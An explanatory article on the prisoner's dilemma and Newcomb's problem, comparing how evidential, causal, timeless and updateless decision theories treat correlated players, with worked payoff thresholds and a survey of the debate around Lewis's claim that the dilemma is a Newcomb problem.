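# Newcomb-like and three-player prisoner's dilemmas, and how decision theories disagree about them

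## What are the prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the rival decision theories?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all would prefer that nobody acted selfishly. It is part of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted. It is part of decision theory, which studies how a single agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. The two subjects overlap when the players in a prisoner's dilemma reason alike, because one player's choice is then good evidence of what another will do. Decision theories that lead to the same choice in most ordinary cases lead to opposite choices here. A third player, who may or may not reason like the other two, complicates this further.

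### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain their idea to psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long term. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of a minor offense.

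The same puzzle can arise without prisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a gentler version in which Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each prefers the other's cap to their own but would most like to have both. Each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it to the other, without knowing what the other will do. Giving the cap away, like staying silent, is called cooperating (C), and keeping it, like confessing, is called defecting (D).

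With numbers for the payoffs, the game looks like this. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **You defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label each payoff with a letter. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting alone (6). R, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate (5). P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating alone (0). Any two-player game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S.

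If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. You get more by defecting either way, so defecting is the dominant move. If the other player reasons the same way, you both defect and get 1 each, when you could have had 5 each. To work out that defecting is dominant, you only need to know your own payoffs, not the other player's payoffs or what they are likely to do.

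Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. When both players cooperate, either gains by switching (5 becomes 6). When one defects and the other cooperates, the cooperator gains by switching (0 becomes 1). When both defect, either player loses by switching alone (1 becomes 0).

The payoffs stand for everything a player cares about, so a player who cares about the other's losses has different payoffs from one who doesn't. The game here is also one-shot, meaning that the players meet only once and can't reward or punish each other later. If they played repeatedly, even a selfish player could have a reason to cooperate now, to influence what the other does next time.

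### Newcomb's problem

*Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026) recounts that William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised Newcomb's problem in 1960 while thinking about the prisoner's dilemma. Newcomb never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it through a common friend, the physicist Martin David Kruskal, and published it in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, you face two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000, and Box 2 holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only Box 2. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted yours. If it expected you to take only Box 2, it put the million there. If it expected you to take both, or to decide by something like a coin toss, it left Box 2 empty. You know all this, and nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

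| | The being expected you to take only Box 2 | The being expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only Box 2** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking only Box 2, or "one-boxing", is that the being has almost certainly foreseen your choice. If you take only Box 2, you will almost certainly leave with a million dollars, and if you take both boxes, you will almost certainly leave with $1,000. The argument for taking both, or "two-boxing", is that the million is either in Box 2 or it is not, and in either case taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only Box 2. This is the same dominance argument as in the prisoner's dilemma, with the being's prediction in place of the other player's move.

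Martin Gardner described the puzzle in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and readers sent in hundreds of pages of letters. Nozick sorted through them for a second column, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only Box 2 and 37 would take both. The remaining 22 suggested ways to cheat or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. Many one-boxers thought two-boxers were hoping to outwit the being. Nozick replied that a committed two-boxer expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is right. The two camps can therefore agree on how much money each kind of chooser is likely to get.

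### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theorists usually rank acts by expected value. For each act, they multiply the value of its outcome in each possible state of the world by that state's probability, and add up the results. The calculation must account for states whose probability depends on the act. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a student who argues that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she would have had more fun not studying. She overlooks that studying makes passing more likely.

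In the chapter's example, she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Studying is worth 1 to her if she passes and −8 if she fails, while not studying is worth 5 if she passes and −2 if she fails. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) applies this method everywhere, using ordinary conditional probabilities:

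EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum is over the possible states S. Here u(A, S) is the value of doing A when the state is S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that you do A. An act scores well on this formula if learning that you were going to do it would be good news.

Causal decision theory (CDT) changes one term:

CDT value of A = Σ P(S // A) × u(A, S)

Here P(S // A) is the probability that S would hold if you were to do A. For the student the change makes no difference, because her studying itself raises her chances. The two probabilities differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Evidence without causation is common. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you should raise your estimate that the next toss will land heads, even though the first toss does not affect the second. If your act has no influence on S, P(S // A) equals P(S)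 for every act open to you.

Suppose the being in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that you value money in proportion to its amount. EDT gives:

- **Only Box 2:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- **Both boxes:** 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin, and would still recommend it with a much weaker predictor. If the being is right with probability p, EDT's expected value is p × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000 for two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever p exceeds 0.5005.

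For CDT, let q be your probability that the million is already in Box 2. Since your choice cannot affect that, q goes into both lines:

- **Only Box 2:** q × $1,000,000
- **Both boxes:** q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The being's 99% record may affect what you think q is, but it cannot change which option is worth more.

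CDT grew out of attempts to deal with this puzzle. Nozick considered a rule that dominance arguments are valid only if the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act, which would have ruled out the argument for two-boxing. He gave the rule up because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was one of two people, one of whom died in his thirties of an inherited disease. The gene for the disease also produces a taste for scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career does not change who his father was. He concluded that what matters is whether an act influences a state, not just whether it is evidence about that state. He also warned that a clear case cannot by itself settle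 a hard one, because the features that make the second case hard may also be reasons to decide it differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the "would" formula to Robert Stalnaker's 1972 letter to David Lewis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Lewis published a version in 1981 that does not use probabilities of "would" statements. In his version, you list the hypotheses about how the things you care about depend causally on what you do, and weight the worth of each act under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's unconditional probability. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that Box 2 is full whatever you do and that it is empty whatever you do, and the calculation is the one above with q.

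### Theories that evaluate a procedure or a policy

EDT and CDT both evaluate individual acts. Other theories start from the procedure that produces the act, or from a policy, which is a rule that gives an act for every situation you might face.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT). *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes it as choosing as though you controlled the output of the computation you carry out, wherever that computation runs. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) describes TDT as a calculation much like CDT's, except that the agent treats its decision as the result of an algorithm that may have other instances, not just as one physical event.

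Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends following the policy that looked best before you received any information about your situation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) connects this with precommitment, because an updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, even if it never had the chance to.

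### A dilemma for three

Bill and Rose each chose between giving something away and keeping it. Many prisoner's dilemmas have this giving form, in which cooperating gives an amount b to every other player and defecting gives an amount d to oneself. In the two-player table above, b = 5 and d = 1, so each player receives 5 if both cooperate, and a lone defector receives 5 + 1 = 6. Not every prisoner's dilemma fits this pattern, because it requires that defecting add the same amount whatever the other player does (T − R = P − S).

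The giving form extends to more players. For example, if there are three players, with b = 3 and d = 2, your payoff is 3 for each other player who cooperates, plus 2 if you defect.

| Cooperators among the other two | You cooperate | You defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |

Three cooperators get 6 each and three defectors get 2 each, so everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. Yet defecting adds 2 to your own payoff in every row, so it is the dominant move, and universal defection is again the only Nash equilibrium. Each defection also reduces the other two players' combined payoff by 6, so the total falls from 18 with no defectors to 14 with one, 10 with two and 6 with three.

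In this three-player game, unlike the two-player one, two players can do better by cooperating than if everyone defected, even when the third player defects. The two cooperators get 3 each and the defector gets 8, whereas all three would get 2 each if they all defected. The defector here is a free rider, someone who gains from others' cooperation without cooperating.

Economists call this kind of game a public goods game. Each player has 5 units of money to keep or pay into a common store, which is multiplied by 1.8 and divided equally among the three. A contribution of 5 becomes 9, so each player receives 3 from it, and the contributor ends up 2 worse off than if they had kept the money. Every payoff is 3 higher than in the table, which doesn't affect the choice.

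In some many-player dilemmas, such as elections, the benefit arrives only if enough people take part. Defecting is then no longer dominant, because a player whose contribution would be just enough to reach the threshold does better to contribute. The giving form has no such threshold, so any reason to cooperate in it has to come from some connection between your move and the others'.

Suppose the other players think as you do, and you know it. You sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, so your choice has no effect on theirs, but your cooperating is strong evidence that they are cooperating too. Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis after them, observed that a player whose partner in a two-player dilemma is a psychological twin faces a Newcomb problem. The dominance argument still applies, since you do better to defect whatever the others do. But players who think alike and cooperate still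 end up with more than players who think alike and defect. Decision theories disagree about what you should do when the other players' moves are correlated with yours but not caused by them.

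## When is a prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem?

The article in which Nozick published Newcomb's problem already contained a prisoner's dilemma between twins, and several writers compared the two puzzles during the 1970s. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem, in which both players are predictable instead of only one. Lawrence Davis argued in 1977 that partners who are enough alike should cooperate, and Howard Sobel discussed the connection in a 1978 manuscript. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, credits all of them but thinks "related" is too weak a word, because in his view a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

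### Lewis's argument

Lewis first rewrites the dilemma with Newcomb's sums of money. Two players sit apart, each with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Each player may take the thousand or leave it, and leaving it gives the other player a million dollars. Taking the thousand is defecting, and leaving it is cooperating. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

| | The other leaves their thousand | The other takes their thousand |
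|---|---|---|
| **You leave yours** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| **You take yours** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. Your own four payoffs are also the same as in Newcomb's problem, and in the same positions.

Lewis then sums up each player's situation in three conditions:

1. You can have a thousand dollars if you want it.
2. You may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you get it.
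3. You get the million if and only if the other player does not take their thousand.

Newcomb's problem has the same first two conditions as the prisoner's dilemma, but its third is that you get the million if and only if someone predicts that you will not take your thousand. In the rest of his argument, Lewis removes inessential details from this condition one by one until it becomes the dilemma's third condition.

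First, the prediction can come before, during or even after your choice without changing the problem, as long as you can't affect the prediction. Predicting in advance is one good way to make sure that you can't.

A Newcomb problem also doesn't require anyone to make a prediction. It only requires a process whose outcome could justify a prediction and determines whether you get the million. For example, a computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box, without anybody forming a belief about you. The condition then becomes that you get the million if and only if a "potentially predictive process" has the outcome that would warrant predicting that you leave your thousand.

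One such process is simulation. Someone could predict your choice by building a replica of you, putting it in a replica of your situation and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The replica's choice is potentially predictive of yours even if nobody observes it. Lewis allows many sorts of replica, some more reliable than others, including an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer and beads on an abacus.

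The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner. If the other prisoner is the replica, you get your million if and only if they do not take their thousand, which is the dilemma's third condition.

Lewis concludes that people who one-box because one-boxers usually get the million hold the same view as people who cooperate because cooperators usually have cooperative partners. Two-boxers and defectors also share a view. Lewis agrees with them, and would defect no matter how alike the players were.

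Critics have disputed the last step most. A stranger in the next cell is usually a poor replica of you, whereas the being in Newcomb's problem is almost always right. So the argument depends on how accurate the prediction has to be for a Newcomb problem.

### How alike the players must be

In Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time.

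The same kind of calculation gives a threshold for any two-player dilemma. Let m, the match probability, be the probability, by your own lights, that the other player makes the same move as you, whichever move you make. EDT then values the two moves as follows:

- **Cooperate:** m × R + (1 − m) × S
- **Defect:** m × P + (1 − m) × T

Cooperating has the higher value when m × (R − P) is greater than (1 − m) × (T − S). Solving for m gives the condition

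m > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

R − P is how much better mutual cooperation is than mutual defection for each player. T − S is how much better it is to be the defector than the cooperator when the moves differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, T − S is greater than R − P, so the threshold is above 1/2. The threshold is also below 1, so EDT recommends cooperating with a perfect copy in every two-player dilemma.

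How far above one half it lies depends on the payoffs. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023), which defends Lewis, uses prison sentences of zero, one, nine and ten years, and also gives a variant of Newcomb's problem with sums that are much closer together. The table below compares these with three other sets of payoffs.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | T − S | R − P | m must exceed |
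|---|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 (Lewis) | 1,001,000 | 999,000 | 0.5005 |
| 0, −1, −9, −10 years (Badici's prison story) | 10 | 8 | 0.556 |
| 6, 5, 1, 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.714 |
| $2,100, $1,100, $1,000, $0 (Badici's variant) | 2,100 | 100 | 0.9545 |

With Lewis's payoffs, EDT and CDT disagree even if your partner matches your choice only slightly more than half the time. In Badici's variant, mutual cooperation is worth only $100 more than mutual defection, so almost no partner except a twin would match you reliably enough to make the two theories disagree.

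Lewis's own formula is more general in one way. The other player may be easier to predict from one of your moves than from the other, so there are two probabilities to consider. Let a be your probability that the other defects given that you defect, and c your probability that the other cooperates given that you cooperate. Lewis calls the average of a and c the "average estimated reliability". In the giving form, where the other's cooperation is worth b to you and your own defection is worth d, EDT values cooperating at c × b and defecting at (1 − a) × b + d. So it recommends cooperating when

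(a + c − 1) × b > d

The quantity a + c − 1 is the probability that the other player cooperates if you cooperate, minus the probability that they cooperate if you defect. This difference is the dependence between the two moves. EDT recommends cooperating when the dependence is greater than d / b, or equivalently when the average of a and c is greater than (1 + d / b) / 2. With d = $1,000 and b = $1,000,000, the threshold for the average is again 0.5005.

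An evidential reasoner can therefore cooperate while expecting the other player to defect. Suppose the payoffs are 6, 5, 1 and 0, where b = 5 and d = 1, and that a is 0.95 and c is 0.3. If you cooperate, the other player will probably defect, so cooperating is worth only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. But defecting is worth even less, 0.05 × 5 + 1 = 1.25.

Lewis's average works only for dilemmas in the giving form, because EDT's recommendation depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any two-player dilemma can take the form of Lewis's table, but this is true only of the order. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains you 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 1.4. If a is 0.5 and c is 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 3. The average of a and c is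 0.7 in both cases, but EDT recommends cooperating in the first and defecting in the second.

Below the threshold, EDT and CDT both recommend defecting. Lewis accepts that this happens if the players are too different, if both tend to choose at random, or if the thousand is worth too much compared with the million. He calls such a case a "non-problem", but adds that one might still call it a version of Newcomb's problem, because it satisfies the three conditions.

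This is generous for players who choose at random. If the other player's choice is no evidence about yours, it is hard to see how it could "warrant a prediction" of what you will do. It is safer to say that a prisoner's dilemma shares the structure of Newcomb's problem when there is some positive dependence between the players' moves, and that decision theories disagree about it when the dependence is strong enough.

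### Sobel on expecting the same move

Sobel argued in 1985 that some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems and some are not. He concentrated on cases in which you are almost sure that the other player will choose as you do. You can be almost sure of this even if your choice is no evidence about theirs.

Suppose you know your own habits and the other player's well enough to be 99% sure that each of you will defect, and the two sets of habits are unrelated. The probability that you both make the same move is then 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. But if you cooperated, you would still be 99% sure that the other player was defecting. With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, EDT values cooperating at 0.05 and defecting at 1.05. EDT therefore recommends defecting, as CDT does, even though the players will almost certainly make the same move.

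Badici accepts that there are such cases but denies that they count against Lewis, because a replica must reason as you do, while the other player in Sobel's cases need only reach the same decision. Lewis's definition of reliability supports this answer. It uses the two conditional probabilities, which are 0.99 and 0.01 here. Their average is exactly 0.5, as for a predictor who does no better than chance, and the dependence is zero. Sobel's cases therefore show that it is a mistake to treat "we will probably do the same" as a reason to cooperate, but Lewis had not made that mistake. They also show why the match probability has to hold whichever move you make.

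### Bermúdez on what the players know

José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that what makes a game a Newcomb problem stops it from being a prisoner's dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, the player is confident that the million depends on a process that predicts their choice. In the dilemma, the player knows only that the million depends on what the other prisoner does. For the dilemma to be a Newcomb problem, Bermúdez argued, the player must be highly confident that the other prisoner is a reliable replica of them. But such a player can't take seriously the two outcomes in which the prisoners choose differently, and so doesn't believe that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which has four possible outcomes.

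*There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defended Lewis's position within the year. Badici gives a fuller reply, reading Lewis's phrase "a certain potentially predictive process" to mean that there is some such process on which your million depends. The other prisoner's choice is such a process, even if it predicts yours badly, so the dilemma's third condition is already an instance of Newcomb's third condition. The players need to know the payoffs and that both of them are rational and in the same position, but they do not need to be confident that they will choose alike.

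The thresholds above support this. If m is 0.7 and the payoffs are 6, 5, 1 and 0, EDT values cooperating at 3.5 and defecting at 2.5, so the theories disagree. Yet the players have a 30% chance of making different moves, which is too high to dismiss. Bermúdez's worry applies only to dilemmas with a very high threshold. In Badici's $2,100 variant, the theories disagree only if the chance of different moves is below 5%.

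Even then, an unlikely outcome is probably still part of the game. The order of the payoffs defines a prisoner's dilemma, and that order does not change when some outcomes become improbable. Excluding unlikely outcomes would also undermine Newcomb's problem, where a near-perfect predictor makes it almost impossible to leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing.

The disagreement is partly about what "Newcomb problem" means. Gallow notes in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, that Bermúdez calls a decision a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. By that definition, a dilemma below the threshold is not a Newcomb problem, and Badici accepts that anyone who defines the term this way has reason to qualify Lewis's thesis. Other writers use the term differently. Huw Price and Yang Liu, for example, hold that you should regard your choice as causing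 the prediction, in which case the two theories agree even about Newcomb's original story.

Bermúdez also has an argument that does not depend on the definition. In realistic cases, he argues, you can gather all the readily available information before you choose about what the predictor did. Your choice is then no further evidence about it, so EDT gives the same advice as CDT. If this is right, real dilemmas rarely reach the threshold. Gallow mentions voters as an apparent counterexample, since finding yourself going to the polls is evidence that people like you are going too. Whoever is right about voters, the argument applies equally to predictors and to fellow prisoners, so it is no reason to separate the two problems.

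### Is a predictor a player?

Walker, another critic of the 2013 argument, replied that it assumes the dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. If it were not, treating the dilemma as a Newcomb problem would not make it any less puzzling. Bermúdez answered in 2015 by distinguishing two kinds of choice. In a parametric choice, the environment fixes everything except your own decision. In a strategic choice, your rational choice depends on what other players choose, and theirs depends on what you choose. The dilemma is a textbook case of strategic choice. Bermúdez gave three reasons why Newcomb's problem is not: the predictor in effect knows what you will do, doesn't really choose, and has no preferences over the outcomes. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, had already raised the point about preferences. Woodward could infer only that the predictor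 wants you to leave with something but not with everything.

Badici answers each reason. A predictor can be reliable without knowing what you will do, and Newcomb's problem doesn't even need a reliable predictor. The predictor does choose, because they could have predicted otherwise and your act does not cause the prediction. They also have preferences, since someone trying to predict correctly prefers the two outcomes in which the prediction is true.

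A predictor who wants only to be right is a player, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. They have no dominant move, since the best prediction depends on what you do, and they don't care whether you take one box or two as long as they foresee it. Sobel's *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* finds that you and the predictor face a prisoner's dilemma only in some versions of the problem. In those versions, you both prefer correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing.

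Lewis, however, claimed that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner takes the predictor's place, not that the chooser and the predictor are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. His claim doesn't depend on what a predictor wants. Walker also later argued that the contrast between parametric and strategic choice is no reason to reject Lewis's view.

The contrast also matters less in this game than in most. The dominance argument uses only your own payoffs. An evidential reasoner also needs to know how likely the other player is to cooperate given each of your moves. The other player's preferences and rationality matter to this calculation only if they are evidence about those probabilities, as a predictor's track record is in Newcomb's problem.

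### Repeated play

Lewis answered people who refuse to draw lessons from stories as strange as Newcomb's by arguing that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", so Newcomb problems are common too. Woodward objects that the common ones are not one-shot games, because countries that put up trade barriers, legislators who trade votes and companies that set prices against a single competitor usually face the same partner repeatedly. Woodward adds that Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem is like the last round of a series, because the predictor has often predicted your choices before. In a long series, a player who always leaves the thousand ends up richer than one who always takes it, even if the predictor is only a little better than chance.

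Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, accepts Lewis's identification of the two problems and uses repetition to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. If taking one box is cooperating, results about repeated dilemmas carry over to Newcomb's problem. Schmidt-Petri concludes that one-boxers are right if the problem repeats an indefinite number of times, and that causal decision theorists, who take both boxes, are right if it happens once.

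Suppose the payoffs in the repeated game are 6, 5, 1 and 0, and your partner will cooperate until you defect and then defect forever. Defecting now gains you 1 in this round but loses you 4 in every later round, so you do better to keep cooperating if the chance of another round is always more than one in five. With Newcomb's sums, any chance above one in a thousand is enough. Mutual defection is also stable, because if your partner will defect in every round whatever you do, you do better to defect too.

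This reason for cooperating is causal, because your move now changes what your partner does later, so it counts under CDT as much as under EDT. The same is true of repeated Newcomb problems if the predictor learns from your past choices. If the predictor does not, your choice in one round has no effect on any other, and causal and evidential theorists will disagree about each round as they do about a one-shot problem.

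Repetition may therefore explain why one-boxing appeals to people, but it does not settle what to do when there is no next round. Schmidt-Petri's answer to the one-shot problem relies on the standard result that players should defect in a one-shot dilemma. That result rests on the dominance argument, which evidential theorists reject when the moves are correlated. Their calculation does not involve later rounds, so it favors one-boxing even if the player will never meet the predictor again.

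## Why do causal and evidential theorists disagree about playing a copy?

Suppose the other player in a one-shot dilemma is a perfect copy of you, who follows the same decision procedure with the same information. The match probability is then 1, which is above EDT's threshold in every two-player dilemma, so EDT recommends cooperating. CDT recommends defecting, as it does against anyone. Evidentialists and causalists can agree about every fact of this game, including how much each player will get, but they disagree about how those facts bear on the choice.

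### The dominance and symmetry arguments

With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, the dominance argument for defecting goes like this:

1. Your move has no effect on your copy's move.
2. If your copy cooperates, you get 6 by defecting and 5 by cooperating.
3. If your copy defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.
4. If an act pays more whatever the situation, and your choice has no effect on the situation, you should choose that act.
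5. So you should defect.

The symmetry argument for cooperating starts from the match between the players:

1. You and your copy will make the same move.
2. So only two outcomes can occur: mutual cooperation, which pays you 5, and mutual defection, which pays you 1.
3. You should compare your acts only by outcomes that can occur.
4. So you should cooperate.

Evidentialists accept that your move has no effect on your copy's. They deny that you should therefore choose the act that gives you a better outcome in every situation, because your act can be evidence about which situation you are in.

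Causalists accept that the two moves will match. They reject the principle that only outcomes that can occur should count.

### What you would have got

The causalist's reason is that "if I cooperate, my copy will cooperate" has two readings. It is true as a statement about what you could infer from your own cooperation, but causalists think it is false as a statement about what would happen if you changed your move. Suppose you and your copy are both about to defect. If you cooperated instead, your copy would still defect, because you have no influence over it, and you would get 0. If you were both about to cooperate and you defected instead, you would get 6. Nobody ever receives the 0 or the 6, but on this view they are what you would have got by choosing differently.

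People often have good reason to consider outcomes that will not occur. Someone standing on a cliff may be certain that they won't step off, and staying put is the right choice because of what would happen if they did. An evidentialist can reply that stepping off is consistent with the facts about the cliff, whereas making a different move from a perfect copy contradicts the description of the game. You are free to cooperate or defect, but neither choice can get you 6 or 0.

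To imagine choosing differently, you have to imagine some other fact being different too, and it is not obvious which. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his sensible friends went mad at once. The father assumes that the bridge is the same and the friends have changed, while the son assumes the reverse. Similarly, when you imagine changing your move against a copy, you can keep the copy's move the same, so that it is no longer a perfect copy, or keep it a perfect copy, so that its move changes with yours.

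Logic alone does not settle this disagreement. Bonanno counts a choice as rational if it is the best one given the player's preferences and beliefs. By this definition, a player who believes that the other would match either move is rational to cooperate, and the belief is logically coherent. To rule it out, game theorists must add the condition that a player's beliefs about the other's move stay the same when the player supposes making a different move. They usually defend this condition by arguing that players who choose separately can't influence each other. But evidentialists already accept that, so the condition assumes the causalist's side of the disagreement.

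Causalists can support it more persuasively by imagining a friend who can see what you can't. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a game show in which you choose between two boxes on behalf of an orphan called Oliver. Box L holds $100 if a predictor expected you to take L, and nothing otherwise. Box M always holds $10 more than L. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so EDT values L at $90 and M at $20. Oliver can see inside the boxes and begs you to take M, as he would whatever he saw. An evidentialist takes L anyway. If Oliver were allowed to say what the boxes hold, the evidentialist would take M, so they would give up $60 of Oliver's money to keep him quiet, because the $30 they would then expect from L is still more than the $20 they expect from M. Gallow doubts that anyone who cared only about Oliver's welfare could rationally do this.

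A friend who could see your copy's move would also always tell you to defect. This is a weaker objection to EDT here, though, because if the friend told you what the copy had done, you would know something the copy did not. You would no longer be perfect copies in the same situation, so an evidentialist could defect without expecting the copy to do the same.

### Superrationality

Some versions of the symmetry argument assume only that the players are rational, not that they are copies. Anatol Rapoport put forward one in 1966, and Davis defended one in 1977 and again in 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis wanted to show that, under certain conditions, rational players should cooperate even in a one-shot game. In these arguments, the players know that both of them are rational, so they expect to reach the same decision,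 just as two good students expect to get the same answer to a sum.

Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known version of the argument for cooperating in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) quotes its central step: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." On this argument, rational players will either all cooperate or all defect. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, so a player who sees this will cooperate. Hofstadter called such players superrational.

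Fourny turns this into a definition for symmetric games, in which all the players have the same options and payoffs. Superrational players consider only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same move, and choose the one with the highest payoff. They therefore cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, both swerve, although each would do better to go straight if the other swerved. Unlike an evidentialist, a superrational player does not need to estimate how likely the others are to make the same move, because Hofstadter holds that rational players must do so.

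But a causalist can agree that all rational players choose alike and still hold that they should all defect. Hofstadter's supporters can say that you are still working out the answer, so both answers are open to you, and whichever you reach will be everyone's. That is a reason to cooperate only if you should choose an act for the evidence it gives about what the others will do, which causalists deny. Superrationality is therefore not a separate argument against CDT. It also needs a stronger assumption than the argument about copies, because it doesn't cover players who might reason badly, whereas a perfect copy would repeat even your mistakes.

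Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, objects that cooperating for reasons of symmetry is unstable. Once a prisoner called Andrea expects both herself and her accomplice Bryan to stay silent, confessing would save her a year in jail, so she should switch. This assumes that Bryan stays silent while Andrea reconsiders, but a perfect copy would reconsider in the same way. Collins also argues that the probability of one prisoner's choice should not depend on the other's, because the choices are causally independent. But causally independent events can still be evidence of each other, as with two tosses of the same biased coin. Collins has a stronger case about two strangers, whose choices may be little evidence of each other even if both are rational.

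### Deterministic twins

The hardest case for CDT is one where the two players' choices are certain to match and the reason is easy to explain. Suppose you are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Someone makes an exact copy of you, moves it light-years away and gives you both the same inputs. Each of you can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for yourself. You both choose at the same moment, so no signal from either choice can arrive in time to affect the other.

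Unless one of the computers malfunctions, you and your copy will do the same thing. Whatever you write on your whiteboard will also appear on your copy's. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail, because your copy would try everything you tried.

Suppose you initially think there is a 1% chance that your copy will send the million. Under CDT, sending then has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and taking has an expected value of $11,000. Yet you know that you will get exactly $1,000,000 if you send and exactly $1,000 if you take. A causalist can say that the CDT values are for comparing acts, not forecasting payoffs, and that all that matters is that taking the thousand adds $1,000 whatever the copy does. But then a causalist twin chooses using a value for sending that it knows is wrong as a prediction.

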